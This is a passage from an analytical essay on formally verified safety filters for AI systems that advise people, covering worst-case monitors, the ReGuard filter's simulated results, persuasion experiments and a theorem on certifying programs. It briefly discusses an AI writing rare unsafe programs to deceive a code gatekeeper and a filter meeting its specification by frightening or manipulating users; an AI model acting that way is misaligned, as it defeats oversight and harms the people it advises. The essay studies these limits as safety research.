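If V is negative, the person's allowed behaviour can lead to failure no matter what the system says from then on.

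Before the person receives each output, the safety filter's monitor checks whether a fallback strategy could still avoid failure after that output, even if the person then behaved in the worst way the model allows. The filter lets the output through if so and otherwise replaces it, for example with the fallback's own output. Pek and colleagues' safety layer for cars works in much the same way.

In Bajcsy and Fisac's example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot tells her to microwave it in a bowl, she may choose a metal bowl and press start before reading anything else. No later message could prevent this, so the filter changes the sentence to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

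The new sentence is safe only if the model of human behaviour rules out a child reading it and using a metal bowl anyway. If the model allows that, no sentence is safe, and neither is silence, because she can put metal in a microwave without any advice. A model that allows people to do anything would therefore leave the filter with no safe output. Bajcsy and Fisac want the system to remain safe under any conceivable behaviour, but they call it an open challenge to make the model pessimistic enough without making the system too cautious.

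Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the monitor rates the starting state as safe and the person takes only allowed actions, the system's internal state never enters the failure set. This guarantee is about the system's own assessment of the situation, so if the child burns her hand and does not mention it, the internal state may stay outside the failure set. The theorem also requires a monitor that correctly predicts whether the fallback will work. Their equation for calculating V step by step averages over what the system may observe next. If two observations are equally likely and lead to values of +3 and −1, the average is positive, so the monitor would approve an output that leads to failure half the time. A hard guarantee would have to use the worst observation instead of the average.

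Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances in the foreseeable future, because the errors of learned models are hard to bound. They offer anecdotal evidence that language models could supply the common-sense part of the failure set. They gave GPT-4 a conversation in which a chatbot explains how to make popcorn to a user whose parents are out, and asked whether the user might have been harmed. GPT-4 replied that the bowl might not be microwave-safe and that steam could build up under the plate covering it.

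### What a filter would need to know about people

To build such a filter for real users, developers would need data on how often people do something outside the allowed set after each kind of output. As with late drivers, it takes about 3,000 people to show that fewer than one in 1,000 ignores a warning, so testing 100 kinds of advice on each of ten groups of users would take 3 million people. Developers would also have to measure how accurately the system infers what a person believes, and whether the fallback still works once the person is frightened or has stopped reading. They would then have to follow up with people after the conversation to find out who was harmed.

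Recent implementations use simulated people instead. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, 2025) presents ReGuard, a filter built from a small language model and trained on simulated outcomes to recognise and replace dangerous outputs. ReGuard steered a simulated car past obstacles and safely to its goal in 77.3 per cent of runs. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning and without special training, did so in 39.5 per cent, and a filter with direct access to the simulator's true state did so in 85.2 per cent. However, ReGuard's monitor detected only 56 per cent of the actions from which its own fallback would fail to recover. In a shopping test, ReGuard kept the cart within a $50 budget in seven of eight cases, the same as GPT-4o.

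In "Backseat AI Driver", the test closest to human advice, ReGuard gives its advice in sentences to a simulated driver, which is another language model. One version of the driver has no particular personality, and the other listens only if the advice seems especially urgent. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action in advance, so it only had to choose the wording.

| Simulated driver | Failures without ReGuard | Failures with ReGuard | Steps at which ReGuard intervened |
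|---|---|---|---|
| No particular personality | 54.7% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Listens only to urgent advice | 67.8% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

ReGuard helped both drivers, but the second still failed in more than half of the runs, even though ReGuard had identified the right action for him. A filter can therefore choose the right action and still fail because the advice comes too late or does not persuade the recipient. The 2025 method also searches for the best AI strategy against a fixed simulated driver instead of the worst-case person of the original game, so it provides no guarantee about other drivers, let alone human ones.

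Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, apply a filter to a slower kind of harm, emotional dependence on a chatbot. Their model has five stages, from using the chatbot as a tool to replacing human relationships with it. At each turn the chatbot chooses a strategy, such as reinforcing companionship or maintaining boundaries, which changes the probability that the user moves to another stage. The filter permits a strategy only if it begins at least one plan for which

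P(no harmful stage in the next L turns | θ) ≥ 1 − δ for every θ in Θ,

where Θ is a set of candidate models of the user and δ is the accepted risk. This combines probabilities with nondeterminism, since the filter assigns no probabilities to the models themselves.

In simulations where protective replies had only a limited effect, planning ahead reduced harm and kept the chatbot about as useful as a simpler filter with memory did. Picano and Niyato used real messages to test how well the system recognises signs of a user's stage, but they did not test whether the filter protects real users. The guarantee does not cover a user who fits none of the candidate models. For users it does cover, the risk can still add up. If L is 10, δ is 1 per cent and every block of ten turns carries the maximum risk allowed, the chance of avoiding a harmful stage over 1,000 turns is about 37 per cent.

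Guarantees for single turns weaken even faster when they are combined over a conversation. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) considers an adversary who slightly alters the messages sent to a language model. Multiplying the guarantees for each turn gives an overall probability of safety above 90 per cent for at most two turns. For example, a guarantee of 95 per cent per turn falls to 90 per cent after two turns and 86 per cent after three.

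Other filters avoid modelling the recipient. *BarrierSteer* (2026) defines a safe region for a language model's internal state and corrects the model as it writes, so it constrains the text but not what a reader does with it. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) models an agent that can choose HALT, an action that hands control to a human and counts as a safe ending. That may be reasonable for an agent that can wait, but when an automated car hands control to its driver, the handover can be the most dangerous moment.

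### A recipient whom the system can change

In the train proof, wind and friction may weaken the brakes by up to a fixed amount, regardless of what the computer does. A recipient differs from these disturbances because the system's outputs can change her beliefs and therefore what she is likely to do. Road users also adapt to automated cars, but cars influence them mainly as a side effect of driving, whereas advice is meant to influence people.

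*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong this influence can be. In four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, an AI system or a human tried to persuade participants of a position on British policy. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the changes with those after a neutral chat.

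| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | Additional effect of AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with participants who had a neutral chat, those who talked to the AI system gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

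Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the elite debaters, and they replied almost at once. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A model of how recipients respond to one version of a chatbot could therefore be wrong for the next version, even if the developer changed only the length of its replies.

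A proof can at least enforce a limit on length. Such a limit resembles the proposal to keep a person safe from manipulation by sending her fewer than N bits. But the restricted AI system still shifted opinions by about ten points, using roughly 350 words per conversation. At one bit per letter, that is about 1,800 bits, so N would have to be lower than that to prevent such a shift.

Participants also had trouble recognising false statements. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied. A safety argument that relies on recipients to reject bad advice would need better evidence that they can, at least when they lack expert knowledge.

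These results do not show that every chatbot influences its users this much. The AI systems had instructions to persuade, the participants were paid volunteers, and the donation involved at most £1. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the effect on a new donation was no longer detectable. But a person can make a donation or take a tablet long before the influence fades.

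A filter that models people can also meet its specification by influencing them. In Bajcsy and Fisac's game, an output improves the system's position if it makes dangerous actions less likely to be in the allowed set, whether it informs the person or frightens her. With the simulated driver who listened only to urgent advice, ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put its suggested action in capital letters. That is appropriate just before a collision, but a medical chatbot trained the same way might learn that exaggerating side effects makes people take fewer tablets. To prevent this, the specification would have to limit how the system may influence people, which is again a rule of conduct.

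Bajcsy and Fisac warn that others could misuse such models to manipulate users. They argue that their approach makes this harder because the filter accounts for all plausible behaviour and does not need to estimate which response is most likely.

### Programs that no rulebook can certify

When the output is code, the gatekeeper can inspect exactly what the recipient will run. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a limit on what such an inspection can achieve. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and wants the two together to classify every program correctly. The theorem has three premises:

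- The programming language can express any computation, and programs have no fixed limit on time or memory.
- The rule judges a program by its visible behaviour, not by its text.
- A machine must be able to check the evidence for each verdict in finite time.

Under these premises, no pair of rulebooks is complete for any of the three requirements that Pérez-Acle studies: never performing a forbidden action, never revealing a secret, and always answering eventually. For the first requirement, the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until the violation happens, but no rulebook can confirm every safe program. For the other two, no rulebook can confirm every safe program, and none can confirm every violation.

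The proof uses Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. A program that works on a puzzle and performs the forbidden action only if it finds a solution is safe exactly if the puzzle has no solution. A rulebook that recognised every safe program of this kind would therefore also recognise every computation that never stops. One of Pérez-Acle's examples searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes. Whether such a number exists is an open problem in mathematics, so nobody can currently say whether the program is safe.

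Omohundro argues, in reply to results of this kind, that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary software. The theorem is compatible with that reply. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can succeed if it has a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The list may leave out other safe programs. The eBPF verifier, which checks small extensions to an operating system's kernel, works this way, and so does proof-carrying code, where each program comes with its own safety proof. Dalrymple's gatekeeper also admits only systems with a proof, so the theorem does not rule it out.

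Such a list always leaves out infinitely many safe programs, some of which need not be much longer than the rulebook itself. One such program searches for evidence that the rulebook certifies it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. A rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program cannot certify this one, so the program never performs the forbidden action and is safe.

A time limit of T steps makes the problem solvable in principle, because the gatekeeper can run each program for T steps and observe what it does. But no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case, since a program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

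Such programs seem rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. A test of eight steps missed up to 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but a test of 128 steps missed none. An AI system trying to deceive the gatekeeper could write the rare kind, which is a reason to refuse any program that lacks a proof instead of relying on tests.

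For advice, the theorem is a smaller obstacle than the difficulty of specifying harm that depends on what a person does. The theorem's forbidden action is a precisely specified event in a program, and Pérez-Acle says that this action is not a model of harm. A developer could avoid the halting problem by building a chatbot that always asks about other medicines before it states a dose, and could prove that it does so. But the proof would not show whether the woman with flu remembers that her cold remedy contains paracetamol.
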